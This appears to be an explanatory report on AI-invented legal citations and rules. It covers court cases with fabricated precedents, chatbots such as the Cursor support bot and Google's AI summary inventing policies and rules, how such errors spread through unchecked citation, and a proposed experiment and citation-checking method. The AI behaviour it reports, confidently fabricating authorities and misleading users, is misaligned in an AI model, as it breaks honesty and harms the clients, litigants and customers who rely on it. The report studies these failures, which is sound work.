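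| Essel insolvency | Apparently the Mumbai tribunal | Invented cases and paragraphs | That tribunal and the appeal tribunal | A suspended director | Her counsel, more than a year |
| *Gummadi* | Trial judge, using an AI tool | Invented cases | The same judge | The defendants | The defendants, about 6 months at most |
| Khaba judgment | The judge; AI suspected | One invented case, many wrong references | The same judge | The father | The father's lawyers, about 4 months |
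| Mississippi order | A law clerk, using Perplexity | Invented statutory phrases and facts | The judge | The state | Lawyers on both sides, 2 days |
| CorMedix opinion | An intern, using ChatGPT | Misreported cases, invented quotations | The judge, then lawyers in another suit | CorMedix | Defense lawyers in both suits, about 3 weeks |
| *Marhabba* | A tax officer; AI suspected | One invented case, three misattributed | The same officer | The company | The company's lawyer, under 6 months |
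| *R v J* | A prosecutor, after an online search | Invented case | The prosecutor and her superior | The accused boy | The boy's lawyers, 5½ months |
| Air Canada | A website chatbot, perhaps not generative | Wrong refund deadline | A customer | The customer and the airline | The airline's staff, 3 months |
| Cursor | A support bot | Invented one-device policy | Customers who canceled | The customers and Cursor | Cursor's staff, 3 hours after a Reddit post |
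| New York City | The city's chatbot | False permissions | Nobody known | The city | Reporters, about 5 months |
| Deloitte in Australia | Deloitte staff, using AI tools | Invented sources and a court quotation | A government department | The department | An outside academic, 7 weeks at most |

People rarely checked what they believed somebody else had already checked. LoDuca signed Schwartz's research, K&L Gates built its brief on another firm's outline, and the Indian appeal tribunal repeated the Mumbai tribunal's list. The Canadian judge Masuhara told National Magazine that he has more confidence in trained lawyers to verify sources, including those their opponents submit. He also asks for the decisions themselves, not just their names and citations, so he relies less on the lawyers' checks.

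Lawyers with a motive to check citations did not always do so. Payne's lawyer missed the invented quotations for months. In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a California appeal, the winning side's lawyer seemed unaware of the invented citations in the opposing briefs until the court raised them, according to McGuireWoods' *California Appellate Court Issues $10K Sanctions in State’s First Published Opinion*. The court gave this as one reason for denying that side its fees. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a 2026 fee dispute in Mississippi described in Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*, both sides filed invented citations.

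In court, the opponents who read a document soon after it appeared found inventions fastest. Officials who reviewed a colleague's or a lawyer's work did worse. Scott signed the prosecutor's draft, and the Chief Crown Prosecutor confirmed a decision that relied on *R v J*. Wilner and the Georgia justices are the main exceptions. These times are probably all shorter than typical, because the table can't include inventions that nobody has caught.

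Trust in lawyers may also distort the wider statistics. *Fictitious case law a systemic problem in Canadian courts* (Macintosh Zheng, 2026) gives a count, by a former litigator who is building a citation checker, of 111 Canadian decisions that flagged invented cases. In 87 of them, people without lawyers had filed the invented cases. The same group accounts for 64% of the British entries that Lee has collected and about 60% of the American cases in Charlotin's database, UNC Law Library reports. If judges check filings from people without lawyers more closely than filings from lawyers, these figures overstate that group's share of the problem.

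### Three readers and a brief with 20 citations

Suppose a model writes a brief with 20 citations and invents 6.57% of them, the rate that Liu and colleagues measured for GPT-5.1. Each citation is then real with probability 0.9343. If errors are independent, the chance that the brief contains at least one invention is:

1 − 0.9343²⁰ ≈ 74%

Suppose, for illustration, that three people read the brief and each would catch 70% of the inventions. If they work independently, the chance that all three miss a given invention is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%. If the second and third readers don't check because they assume the first one did, that chance is 30%, about 11 times as high. The chance that at least one invention remains in the brief rises from about 3.5% to about 33%.

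Real readers fall somewhere in between, and occasional checks help only a little. If the two later readers each check one citation in ten, 26% of the inventions still get through. The share can also rise above 30%, and everything may pass, if the first reader skips the check because two more people will see the brief. Liu and colleagues point out that when the filer skips this work, it falls to opponents, clerks and judges, whom courts have described as badly placed to do it.

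The 74% depends on errors being independent, and they probably aren't. All seven cases cited in one filing in *Shahid* appear to be invented. Errors also cluster in research papers. *GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) checked 2.2 million references in 56,381 papers on AI and computer security and found 739 that could not be traced or had a badly wrong title. Sixty-eight papers contained two or more of these, compared with the five or so expected if they were scattered at random, although longer reference lists may explain some of the difference.

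When invented citations cluster, fewer briefs contain any, but the affected briefs contain more. At the 6.57% rate, the average brief has 1.3 invented citations. If they always came in groups of five, only about 26% of briefs would contain any. A reader who spot-checked a few citations in one of those briefs would also be more likely to find the problem.

### Counting readers from misprints

Scientists copied citations without opening the source long before language models existed. In *Read before you cite!*, Simkin and Roychowdhury used repeated misprints to estimate how often, since an author who repeats somebody else's misprint has probably copied the citation from another reference list. They looked at a physics paper with about 4,300 citations, 196 of which contained a misprint in the volume, page or year. There were only 45 different misprints, and the most common one appeared 78 times.

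At least 151 of the 196 therefore look like copies. If one generously assumes that everyone who made a new misprint had read the paper, the share of readers R is the number of distinct misprints D divided by the total T:

R ≈ D ÷ T = 45 ÷ 196 ≈ 0.23

An author can make a new misprint while copying, though, so Simkin and Roychowdhury built a model that allows for this. Each new author uses the original with probability R and otherwise copies an earlier citation. Either way, the author adds a new misprint with probability M. After N citations there should be D = N × M distinct misprints. A new citation can be wrong because the author has just made a misprint, or because the author has faithfully copied an old one. Once the misprinted share T/N settles down, it must satisfy:

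T/N = M + (1 − R) × (1 − M) × T/N

Replacing M with D/N and solving for R gives:

R = (D ÷ T) × (N − T) ÷ (N − D) = 0.2296 × 4,104 ÷ 4,255 ≈ 0.22

The share had not quite settled after 4,300 citations, because the chain started with a correct citation. Correcting for this lowers the estimate to 0.17. Putting 0.17 back into the corrected formula predicts about 195 misprints, compared with the 196 observed.

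Simkin and Roychowdhury underestimated the chance that two authors independently make the same slip. They put it at one in 10,000, based on a four-digit page number with one wrong digit, but there are only 36 such numbers, since each of the four digits can be wrong in nine ways. Coincidence is very unlikely to explain 78 copies of one misprint, but it may explain some of the rarer repeats, in which case the true share of readers is higher than 17% to 22%.

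The estimate also varies a lot between papers. In *Theory of citing* (Simkin and Roychowdhury, 2011), the same formula gives between 11% and 58% for twelve well-known physics papers. The researchers concede that copying a citation doesn't strictly prove that the citing author never read the paper. The method measures who took the details from the source. This is more useful here, because an author who does that will notice if the source doesn't exist.

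### How citations turn a guess into a fact

In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, Greenberg (2009) studied how a scientific claim can come to be accepted as fact through repeated citation. The claim was that β amyloid, a protein known from Alzheimer's disease, also builds up in and damages the muscles of people with the muscle disease inclusion body myositis. Greenberg mapped the 675 citations in 242 papers that discussed it.

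Ten of the papers contained the most relevant laboratory data. Four of them, all from one laboratory, supported the claim, and the other six weakened or contradicted it. The four supporting papers received 94% of the 214 citations to the ten. Two of the other six came from the same laboratory, so other authors were apparently avoiding the results rather than the researchers.

Greenberg also counted citation paths, chains in which one paper cites a second, the second cites a third, and so on. One review article with no data of its own appeared in 63% of them. Three papers had cited a study as confirming the claim, although it found no β amyloid in three of five patients and only a few affected fibers in the others. Ten years later, 7,848 supporting paths ran through those three citations. Path counts exaggerate the growth in support because one new citation can create hundreds of paths. Between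 1996 and 2007, the number of supporting paths grew 777-fold, while the number of supporting citations grew only sevenfold.

Some papers cited a guess as if it were a fact. One study had suggested that β amyloid deposits "may represent early changes" of the disease, and a later paper cited it as support for the statement that they do come first. In the terms used for court filings, this is misattributed authority, as in the CorMedix opinion.

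Other researchers have used the method since. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* reports the same pattern in 51 studies of surgery for cancer that has spread to the lungs, where a paper questioning the surgery received only two citations. *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support* traces two sets of claims through thousands of documents and counts how many citation chains end in a document that does not make the claim, or makes it without a source. Lawyers could test a rule the same way, by following its citations back to see whether they reach a text that a legislature or court issued.

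Greenberg describes the result as an information cascade, the economic term for people sensibly setting aside their own doubts because of what others before them have done. Suppose each reader's first impression of a case, real or invented, is right 70% of the time, and that both kinds are equally common. An invented case then has a 9% chance of looking real to the first two readers, who accept it. A third reader who finds it suspicious weighs two favorable opinions against one doubt and puts the odds that it is real at 7 to 3. The third reader therefore accepts it too, as does everyone after that, whatever their own first impression.

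This reasoning works only if the earlier readers formed their own opinions. Scott's signature on the *Payne* order, for example, was no evidence that anyone in her chambers had looked up the cases. Unlike the people in the textbook cascade, lawyers can look up the case instead of guessing.

### True and false news on Twitter

The best-known study of how falsehoods spread, *The spread of true and false news online* (Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, 2018), traced stories on Twitter that six fact-checking organizations had judged true or false. The data covered about 126,000 unbroken chains of retweets, each starting from one original tweet, by about three million people. True stories took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people. False stories were 70% more likely to be retweeted, even after the researchers allowed for differences between the accounts. False stories also differed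 more from what users had recently seen than true stories did.

Vosoughi and colleagues had also found that false stories spread in longer and more branching chains. When Juul and Ugander compared true and false stories with chains of the same size in *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size* (2021), the differences in shape largely disappeared. False stories therefore seem to spread in much the same way as true ones, except that each person who sees one is more likely to pass it on. The shape of a chain is also uncertain because it has to be reconstructed. *Information diffusion assumptions can distort our understanding of social network dynamics* (2024) points out that nobody has a record of the actual chains to test a reconstruction against, and that the method of reconstruction changes which users look influential.

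A small difference in how often people pass something on can make a large difference in how far it spreads. If each adoption leads to r more on average, and r is below 1, an invention is adopted an average of 1 ÷ (1 − r) times in total. That is twice when r is 0.5 and ten times when r is 0.9. The physics misprints appear 4.4 times each on average, which corresponds to an r of 0.77.

The speed and novelty findings probably don't carry over to courts. Retweeting takes a second and nobody has to answer for it, while a lawyer signs a brief and usually faces an opponent who wants it to fail. Lawyers also look for settled law, so novelty should count against a case. *Citation Cascade and the Evolution of Topic Relevance* (2020) adds that a citation, unlike a retweet, can change the content it passes on, and that the change may be large after several generations. Greenberg's muscle study is therefore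 a better guide to misstated holdings than the Twitter data.

### Copying and fresh invention

People often copy invented authorities within a single case, as Leslie did from one brief to the next, but copying between cases seems to be rare. Only one other court has cited *Varghese*, the most famous invented case, and it did so as a warning.

Litigants caught citing fake cases tend to cite different ones next. In a Wisconsin appeal from August 2024, listed by Charlotin, a credit union told the court that its opponent, Mehlhorn, who had no lawyer, had cited nonexistent cases. Her reply cited eight new cases instead of defending the old ones, and the court could not find at least four of the eight. In *LeTennier*, a New York foreclosure case described in NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage*, the borrower's opening brief contained six nonexistent cases. After the lender's lawyer exposed them, the borrower's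 side cited more. If these litigants were copying from a common stock of fake cases, they would be more likely to repeat the old ones.

An invented case is likely to be new rather than copied from an earlier brief, for two reasons. A model asked for support generates names and facts to suit the dispute, and asking it again is no harder than copying from a stranger's brief. Lawyers also find cases mostly through databases, which have no separate entry for an invented one. But databases do include judges' opinions, so lawyers can find and repeat an invention that appears in one, which is how the errors in the CorMedix opinion reached a second suit.

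The evidence has a large gap, however. Macintosh Zheng counted at least 211 invented cases in Canada, but in 54 of the 111 decisions the court did not name the citations, so nobody can search for them in other filings. Naming them would help researchers but would also spread the fake names, as Castel's appendix did. With a full list, researchers could divide the number of distinct inventions by total appearances, as Simkin and Roychowdhury did with misprints. A result close to 1 would mean that nearly every appearance was a new invention. A lower result could reflect copying, but one model might also give the same fake case to two strangers.

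Academic references are easier to copy, and wrong ones do recur. Xu and colleagues found the same wrong title in 16 papers at three conferences. It referred to a real paper on image recognition, *AugMix*, and probably came from the "cite" button on OpenReview, a site that hosts conference papers. In their accompanying survey, 73% of respondents took references from a similar button on Google Scholar and only 5% from other papers. Sixteen papers can therefore contain the same mistake without any author having copied it from another paper, but Simkin and Roychowdhury's method would wrongly count the repeats as a chain of copying.

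Xu and colleagues traced one clear chain in which papers copied a faulty reference from a prominent article. But that error, like the *AugMix* one, concerned a work that exists, and neither is known to come from AI. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) calls it an open question whether later authors copy "chimeric" references, which combine the title, authors and identifier of different works. An earlier version of that study projected that such errors would accumulate from one survey article to the next, but the study's revised fabrication rate, around 0.1%, no longer supports this. The odd combinations could at least help trace copying, as misprints did.

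An invented reference can spread when researchers copy it without checking. In a survey of 94 researchers by Xu and colleagues, 41.5% said they paste in reference entries without checking them. Among the 30 who answered as reviewers, 77% did not check references thoroughly. Of all respondents, 91.5% said authors are mainly responsible for accurate citations, so reviewers may not feel obliged to check them.

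### AI search tools as a second reader

A person who doubts a citation may search for it online, and now often sees another AI answer first. In July 2025, Iowa's attorney disciplinary board asked the state's supreme court to strike filings by Royce Turner, a suspended lawyer who wanted his license back. The filings cited a nonexistent case, *In re Mears*. Midwest Frontier AI Consulting's *When Two AIs Trick You* describes what happened when its author searched for the case.

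Google's AI summary presented the invented case *In re Mears* as a real decision about lawyers' fees, with links to a different *Mears* case from 2013. A later search produced a different description, with links to a case about a pork producer. Perplexity's browser, Comet, described it as "a 2022 Iowa Supreme Court decision" but reported that it could find no details. A few searches by one person can't show how often this happens, but they show that AI tools can repeat an invented name while making up new content for it each time. A second tool's agreement is weak evidence that a case exists when the name in the question was enough to prompt that agreement.

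The clearest case of an invented rule copied across the web is a supposed Pennsylvania requirement that lawyers disclose any use of AI in court filings. Above the Law's *Google’s AI Summary Invents State Ethics Rules* (2026) reports that Google's summary in 2026 listed the requirement as in force since August 2024. Pennsylvania has no such statewide rule. Some individual judges require disclosure, and two bar associations published an opinion on AI in 2024 that they called "advisory only". Brian Alenduff, who tracks such rules, believes the false one began in a blog post by the legal software company Paxton. The same wording appears on the site of another company, Twinladder.

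Nobody has established whether a person or a model wrote the original post, or whether Twinladder took the wording from Paxton or from Google. Either way, a lawyer who checked Google's answer against both sites would have found the rule stated three times, probably all from one origin. The journalist Thomas Germain showed how easily false claims can spread when he posted online that he was a champion hot-dog eater, and both ChatGPT and Google repeated it. Pennsylvania lawyers who believed the false rule would have lost little by disclosing their use of AI, but a false rule that extended a filing deadline could have made a client lose the case.

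## Whether invented rules persuade more than invented facts

The cases so far might suggest that people accept an invented rule more readily than an invented fact, but no known experiment has tested this by comparing how often people believe or act on false rules and false facts from an AI system. The closest studies are about how people follow genuine rules, rate legal advice or defer to AI on questions of fact.

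A rule will usually change behavior more than a fact, even if people believe both equally, because rules prescribe actions and most facts don't. A fair comparison therefore needs a rule and a fact that are reasons for the same action, such as "staff may not stack these crates more than two high" and "these crates collapse if staff stack them more than two high". The hypothesis is that if both statements are false and come from the same AI system in the same confident tone, the supposed rule will lead more people to keep their stacks low than the supposed fact will.

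Rules could also do more damage without being any more convincing:

chance of acting on a false statement = chance that no check exposes it × chance of acting on it if no check does

Suppose readers detect 20% of false rules and 40% of false facts, and act on half of the rest. They then act on 40% of the false rules and 30% of the false facts, even though an undetected rule is no more persuasive than an undetected fact.

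### Hart and Raz on why people obey rules

The legal philosophers H.L.A. Hart and Joseph Raz thought that a rule gives people a different kind of reason from a fact. For someone who accepts a legal system, a law is a reason to act because it is the law, whatever it requires. Philosophers call such a reason content-independent. Raz added that a legal rule is an "exclusionary" reason, meaning that it replaces the ordinary reasons for and against an act instead of joining them. A driver who stops at a red light on an empty road at 3 a.m. does not weigh the delay against the risk of a crash. Raz justified this by arguing that a legitimate authority has already weighed those reasons, usually better than the driver would.

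Anyone who has stacked crates may draw on that experience to dispute a false claim that they collapse. If the false claim is instead that the company forbids tall stacks, readers can question only whether the company ever did so. But Hart and Raz were describing rules that exist. On Raz's account, an invented rule gives nobody a reason to obey, because no authority made it. An invented rule is more persuasive than an invented fact only if readers who stop asking whether a rule is wise also stop asking whether it is real.

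Hoeft, Kurschilgen and Mill (2025), in *Norms as obligations*, tested part of Raz's theory in an online game with 784 people. Each player chose between option A, worth six tokens, and option B, worth five. The choice also affected a second person, and B was equally likely to help or hurt that person. Before choosing, players could find out whether B would help or hurt. Some saw a written request to choose A, some a written request to choose B, and the rest no request.

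The share of players who looked up the effect on the other person was 32% without a request and 25% with one (p = 0.04). It was the same for both requests, as Raz's theory predicts. The evidence is fairly weak because Hoeft and colleagues had not registered their hypotheses in advance and had only about an even chance of detecting a difference between the two requests.

The players knew that the request came from the experimenters. They skipped information about its consequences, so the result does not show that people fail to ask where a rule came from. Another result may matter more for invented rules. In half of the games, looking up the effect cost one cent, and this cut the share of players who did so from 37% to 18%. That is more than twice the drop that the requests caused.

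People also obey rules that have no apparent purpose. In *Why people follow rules*, Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo (2025) ran experiments with 14,034 participants, most of whom had to move a circle across a screen while the money they could earn shrank. The instructions included a rule to wait at a red light. Waiting cost participants about half of their possible earnings, breaking the rule hurt nobody, and there was no penalty. Even so, 70% waited. Among participants who first answered questions about how the payments worked, 58% waited.

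An invented rule therefore does not have to make sense for people to obey it. But pure respect for rules explains only some of this obedience. When Gächter and colleagues asked participants what they would do if various shares of other people broke the rule or approved of breaking it, fewer than a quarter chose to wait in every case. Many of the others followed the rule only if enough other people did or expected it.

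### What a reader can learn without opening the source

An invented rule is harder to disprove by observation than an invented fact. Someone who reads in a chatbot's answer that a bridge has collapsed can drive there and see that it hasn't. If the answer is instead that trucks may not use the bridge, seeing a truck on it proves little, because the driver may be breaking the rule. A person has to check the text of the rule or ask the body that would have made it. Events can even seem to confirm an invented rule, as when a fault in Cursor logged users out in a way that matched the one-device policy its bot had invented.

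Other people's behavior is still some evidence of whether a rule exists. If nobody in a town obeys a supposed rule, a newcomer has a reason to doubt it. In one of the experiments by Gächter and colleagues, participants watched other players' circles before deciding whether to wait at the light. About 77% waited when they saw no one else, and 55% still waited when they saw six others run the light.

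This argument distinguishes invented rules only from facts that people can check by looking, such as whether a bridge has collapsed. To find out that a study was invented, a reader has to search for the publication, much as a lawyer has to search for a case.

Observation matters partly because it provides feedback. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed five questions about science, logic, probability and general facts with an AI assistant that argued either for the right answer every time or for the wrong answer every time. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to follow the accurate assistant 67% of the time and the inaccurate one 21%. Without this feedback, the inaccurate assistant persuaded them 48% of the time, and the accurate one persuaded them no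 more often.

People who obey a false prohibition seldom get such feedback. A shop owner who puts up an unnecessary notice is never fined for lacking it, and may take this as a sign that the notice works. If rules generally produce less feedback than facts, people should be slower to learn that an AI system is unreliable about rules. Jones and colleagues did not test this, since none of their questions concerned a rule. Their questions were also deliberately hard. In a trial run, students choosing between two options answered only 47% correctly, so participants had little knowledge to help them resist.

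### Why an odd rule can still seem real

People are more likely to doubt a strange fact than a strange rule. *The emergence of human prosociality* describes conventional norms as arbitrary, meaning that they could have been different, like the side of the road people drive on. Most adults have also dealt with a tax form or refund policy that made no sense to them. So a reader who finds an AI system's description of a filing requirement bizarre may blame the legislature instead of the AI.

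The readiness to see rules may start early. In *Young Children See a Single Action and Infer a Social Norm* (Schmidt, Butler and colleagues, 2016), three-year-olds watched an adult perform an action once, with nothing in the adult's words or behavior to suggest a rule. When a puppet later did it differently, the children objected as if it had broken a rule. Schmidt and colleagues called the children "promiscuous normativists" because they saw what one person did and inferred that everyone ought to do it. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Anthropology's *Children overeagerly seeking social rules* contrasts this with the traditional view that children learn norms through instruction and prohibition.

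*Rethinking Norm Psychology* offers a simpler explanation. The puppet's action surprised the children and spoiled a pleasant routine, and they had already learned that words like "No!" and "must" change what others do. They may have wanted the familiar action back without believing in any rule. Researchers could test which explanation is right by making the puppet's "right" and "wrong" actions equally familiar. Until someone does, the experiment is uncertain evidence even about children. It also concerns rules the children inferred for themselves, not false rules they heard from someone else.

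In *Young children conform more to norms than to preferences*, Li, Britvan and Tomasello (2021) came closer to comparing rules with facts. They asked 104 children, aged about three and a half, to choose items for a pretend tea party. Another person then endorsed a less appealing item, either as a norm ("For tea parties at Duke, we always use this kind of snack") or as a preference ("For my tea party today, I feel like using this snack"). Each child had two chances to give up their own choice, and did so an average of 0.56 times for a norm and 0.37 times for a preference.

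The effect appeared whether the speaker was an adult or a six-year-old, so deference to adults does not explain it. But a preference is a poor substitute for a fact, since nobody has to share another person's taste in snacks. The norm was also worded as a factual claim about what a group always does. Li and colleagues chose that wording to avoid words like "should", so their result could also show the influence of a false factual claim about other people.

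*Do Children Copy an Expert or a Majority?* found no such advantage. Children saw an action performed twice, in either a practical or a normative setting. In the practical setting, 20 of 22 copied the repetition, compared with 17 of 22 in the normative setting, but the difference was not significant. Most children copied the repetition in each setting, which left little room for a norm to increase copying.

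### The look of legal advice

A citation suggests that somebody has found the source and read it. A brief nearly persuaded the special master in *Lacey*, partly because it seemed to rest on authorities he could look up. Academic references have the same effect, so citations alone cannot make a false rule more convincing than an invented study. They may still give rules an advantage in everyday use, because a chatbot is more likely to include a section number when it answers a question about a law than when it answers one about a household repair.

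In *Objection Overruled!* (2024), Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues asked people in the UK how confident they would feel acting on short pieces of legal advice. GPT-4o and three lawyers had answered the same 18 questions about traffic, planning and property law. Participants rated each answer from 1 to 9.

| Participants | Average for GPT-4o | Average for lawyers |
|---|---|---|
| 50 who did not know who wrote each answer | 7.23 | 6.74 |
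| 50 who knew | 7.42 | 7.30 |
| 78 in a repeat of the experiment, who did not know | 7.08 | 6.82 |

The difference was statistically significant only when participants did not know the source. Another 110 people tried to tell the two kinds of answer apart and did slightly better than chance. Given one answer of each kind, they would have ranked the lawyer's as more lawyer-like about 59% of the time.

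GPT-4o's answers were shorter than the lawyers' but harder to read, and Schneiders and colleagues suggest that participants may have mistaken complexity for quality. The lawyers also hedged more. One question concerned a ticket under "Section 5(1)(a) of the Road Traffic Offenses law". GPT-4o's answer repeated that name and described the section as banning people from causing unnecessary obstruction. The lawyer presumed the ticket referred to section 5 of the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984, which deals with breaches of local traffic orders. GPT-4o's version therefore looks like an invented rule, and it was stated more confidently than the lawyer's answer.

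Schneiders and colleagues did not grade the advice for accuracy, so their averages do not show whether people favored false law. They published the answers and individual ratings, so lawyers could grade GPT-4o's 18 answers and researchers could then test whether participants rated the wrong ones as highly as the right ones. This would take little work, but 18 answers is a small sample, and participants stated their confidence without having to act on it.

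The wording typical of rules seems to influence language models. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) measured how often 16 models agreed with claims in the text they received. Commands, formal language and appeals to authority made the models more likely to agree, while questions and weakly worded claims made them less likely to. The simple language adults use with small children also increased agreement, so the effect is not limited to an official tone. The result is not evidence about human readers, but it matters when one AI system summarizes a document that another wrote.

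### The cost of ignoring a real rule

People may obey a rule that they doubt, because ignoring a real rule can cost more than obeying a false one. Suppose a chatbot's answer states that every shop must display a certain notice. Printing the notice costs $20, and the fine for not displaying it, if the rule is real, is $1,000. Let p be the owner's estimate of the chance that the rule is real. Obeying costs $20 either way, while ignoring the rule costs p × $1,000 on average. Obeying is cheaper than ignoring it whenever:

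p > 20 ÷ 1,000 = 2%

An owner who is 95% sure the rule is false should therefore still print the notice if the only alternative is to ignore the rule. This changes if the owner can check whether the rule exists. Suppose checking takes $5 worth of the owner's time and always gives the right answer, so the owner pays for the notice only if the rule exists.

| Chance that the rule is real | Ignore it | Obey without checking | Check, then obey if it is real |
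|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $50 | $20 | $6 |
| 50% | $500 | $20 | $15 |
| 90% | $900 | $20 | $23 |

Checking is the best choice for an owner who doubts the rule, but not for one who is 90% sure it is real. A plausible invented rule that costs little to obey can persist for years among sensible people because they wouldn't save money by looking it up. If checking meant paying a lawyer $300, even an owner who was 95% sure the rule was false would do better to print the notice.

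The argument depends on the stakes, so it also applies to some facts. Someone who reads that a heater may catch fire will probably unplug it without much proof. With permissions, the greater risk comes from believing the claim. An employer who acts on a false permission to keep workers' tips risks a penalty, and so has more reason to check it than to check a false ban. If people respond to these risks, false duties and bans should spread more easily than false permissions.

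Deadlines show the same asymmetry. *Position* (Taranukhin and Shwartz, 2026) gives the example of someone who has lost a federal civil case against the Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether they have 30 days to appeal. The 30-day limit is real, but it applies between private parties, and the limit is 60 days when a federal agency is involved. Someone who wrongly believes they have 30 days has to hurry, but someone who lost to a private company and wrongly believes they have 60 days may lose the right to appeal.

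Expected costs explain only part of why people obey rules. In a later version of their traffic light game, Gächter and colleagues gave rule-breakers either a 10% or a 90% chance of losing all their earnings. Breaking the rule also canceled a $1 donation to charity. Waiting still cost about half the earnings, so a player who cared only about money would have run the light at the 10% risk and waited at the 90% risk. But 62% of players waited at the 10% risk and 78% at the 90% risk, compared with 61% when there was no risk of punishment.

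### How acceptance can make a rule real

The philosopher John Searle argued that some facts exist only because people accept them. His formula for such facts is "X counts as Y in context C", as when a piece of paper counts as money in a country because people there treat it as money. The temperature at which water boils doesn't depend on what people believe. If a company's managers believe in a login limit that a chatbot invented, and enforce it against customers, the company in practice has that limit.

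An old legal maxim, *communis error facit jus* ("common error makes law"), covers something similar. In one Roman example, a runaway slave named Barbarius Philippus became a praetor, a senior magistrate, while people believed he was free. The jurist Ulpian thought his decrees should stand, out of regard for the people who had brought him their cases. The maxim mostly protects people who relied on someone who seemed to hold an office. It does not oblige a court to accept an invented precedent, and the Indian Supreme Court and Judge Opperman in Johannesburg both refused to treat invented cases as law.

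An invented rule is more likely than an invented fact to become real through a chain of genuine decisions. If several courts had followed Neals's mistaken account of *Intelligroup* before he withdrew it, later judges could have cited those courts without citing *Intelligroup*. But this explains why a rule may last once people believe it, not why they believed it in the first place. Some false claims of fact can also become true. For example, a rumor that a bank is failing can cause it to fail by leading customers to withdraw their money.

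### Reasons to doubt the hypothesis

Many invented rules are easier to refute than invented facts. A reader who has the name and section number of an invented statute can often expose it in minutes, while refuting a false claim about how well a drug works may require reviewing a whole field of research. The difference is smaller for court decisions because, as Liu and colleagues point out, litigants without subscriptions to commercial databases have more trouble checking citations. Outsiders cannot look up a company's internal policy, so an invented policy may be no easier to refute than an invented fact. Searching for the text also fails to expose a real rule that does not apply, such as the 30-day limit in the Veterans Affairs example.

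In a lawsuit, clients pay lawyers to attack the other side's legal claims. Few factual claims in a school plan or a consultant's report are read by anyone with the same motive. False rules should therefore succeed less often in court than false facts do in such documents, but this doesn't protect a customer or a small business asking a chatbot about a policy.

Invented law may also be prominent because it is more likely to be exposed than invented facts are. Suppose people act on 1,000 false rules and 1,000 false facts, and 20% of the rules but only 2% of the facts become public. Observers would know of 200 rules and 20 facts, and might conclude that rules are ten times as persuasive. Courts add to this gap because judges publish their reasons when they catch an invented case, while no ruling is published when a family believes a false fact about its boiler. The known cases could also understate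 how persuasive invented rules are, if nobody has caught the most convincing ones.

People already defer to AI on facts so often that invented rules may not be much more persuasive. In another experiment by Jones and colleagues, participants followed AI advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65% of the time on questions unrelated to law. The AI assistants also had little advantage when they argued for the truth.

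People do not always defer to AI, either, and nothing suggests that they defer more readily on facts than on rules. In 19.3% of the trials in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025), people's beliefs moved in the opposite direction from the AI's answer. Misreading accounted for much of this, as beliefs moved the opposite way in 75% of the trials in which participants had misunderstood the answer's position, compared with 13% of the others. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) cites a medical study with 1,298 participants in which the models alone identified the relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases. People using those models identified them in less than 34.5% of cases, no better than people using their usual sources. Users can fail to take up even correct advice, so a confident false rule will not necessarily change what they do.

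People probably catch fewer false rules than false observable facts when they can't easily look up the source, and they have good reason to obey a rule they doubt if it is easy to follow. But there is little evidence that they find a false rule more believable than a false fact that is equally hard to check.

### An experiment that would decide the matter

Researchers could test the hypothesis with the crates. Participants would run a simulated warehouse online, with advice from an AI assistant. In the practice rounds, the assistant would make true and false statements about both rules and facts, in equal numbers, so that everyone knew it could be wrong. In the final round, it would tell half the participants that the company forbids stacks of more than two crates, and the other half that taller stacks collapse. Both statements would be false.

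The two groups' tasks would have to match in every other way. Each participant would earn an extra 50 cents for adding a third crate, and would be told that ignoring a true statement, whether a rule or a fact, would lose them $2. After a 20-second wait, a link would open the company rulebook for one group and the crates' test report for the other. Both documents would plainly show that the assistant was wrong. Half of each group would also see a citation to a section of the rulebook or a page of the test report. The researchers would record who opened the link and who added the third crate, then ask everyone how likely the statement had seemed to be true.

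The experiment would need many participants, because the effect may be small. Suppose the researchers wanted an 80% chance of detecting a difference in checking as large as the one Hoeft and colleagues found, 32% against 25%, at the usual 5% significance level. The number needed in each group is:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.32 × 0.68 + 0.25 × 0.75) ÷ 0.07² ≈ 650

The four groups would total about 2,600 people. The researchers should register the design and main comparison in advance, which Hoeft and colleagues did not do.

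If more people kept to two crates after reading the rule than after reading about collapsing crates, even though both groups could check equally easily, the hypothesis would be right for this setting. The belief ratings would show whether the rule's readers believed it more or obeyed it despite their doubts. If the groups behaved alike, the researchers could run a second version in which participants who read about collapsing crates could test a stack, while the others still had only the rulebook. A gap only in the second version would mean that false rules survive because people cannot observe that they are false, not because rules have special authority.

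A third version could replace the ban with a false permission to stack higher and compare it with a false claim that taller stacks are safe. If the expected-cost argument is right, any advantage for rules would shrink or disappear. The researchers should also repeat the main comparison with law clerks and tax officers, using draft decisions instead of crates, because online volunteers have no professional habit of looking up citations and no colleagues they assume have already checked them.

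## Checking citations by machine

Much of the work of checking a citation is routine enough for software. In August 2025 the New York lawyer Steven Feldman wrote in a brief that his opponents relied on *Himmelstein v. Comcast of the D.C., LLC* for an argument about New York's law on deceptive business practices. He gave the reference as 908 F.3d 49 and the court as the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. A checker would take this citation through five steps:

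1. Extract the case name, the volume, series and page, any quotation, and the claim that the case is supposed to support.
2. Look up the volume and page. Page 49 of volume 908 exists, so a checker that stopped here would pass the citation.
3. Compare the name with the case printed on that page. It is *United States v. Camara*, a criminal appeal in a different court, so the citation fails.
4. Search the opinion for any quoted words.
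5. Read the opinion and judge whether it supports the claim.

A database search can show whether a case exists and whether its name matches the reference. If the database holds the full opinion, a text search can show whether the quoted words appear in it. Deciding whether the opinion supports the claim takes judgment.

A checker that accepts near matches on names alone can mistake one case for another. Feldman made this mistake when he defended his citation with a screenshot of a Google Scholar search that showed a real 2013 decision, *Himmelstein v. Comcast of the Dist., LLC*. In *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC* (2026), Judge Failla pointed out that this decision has a different reference, concerns credit reports and never mentions the New York law.

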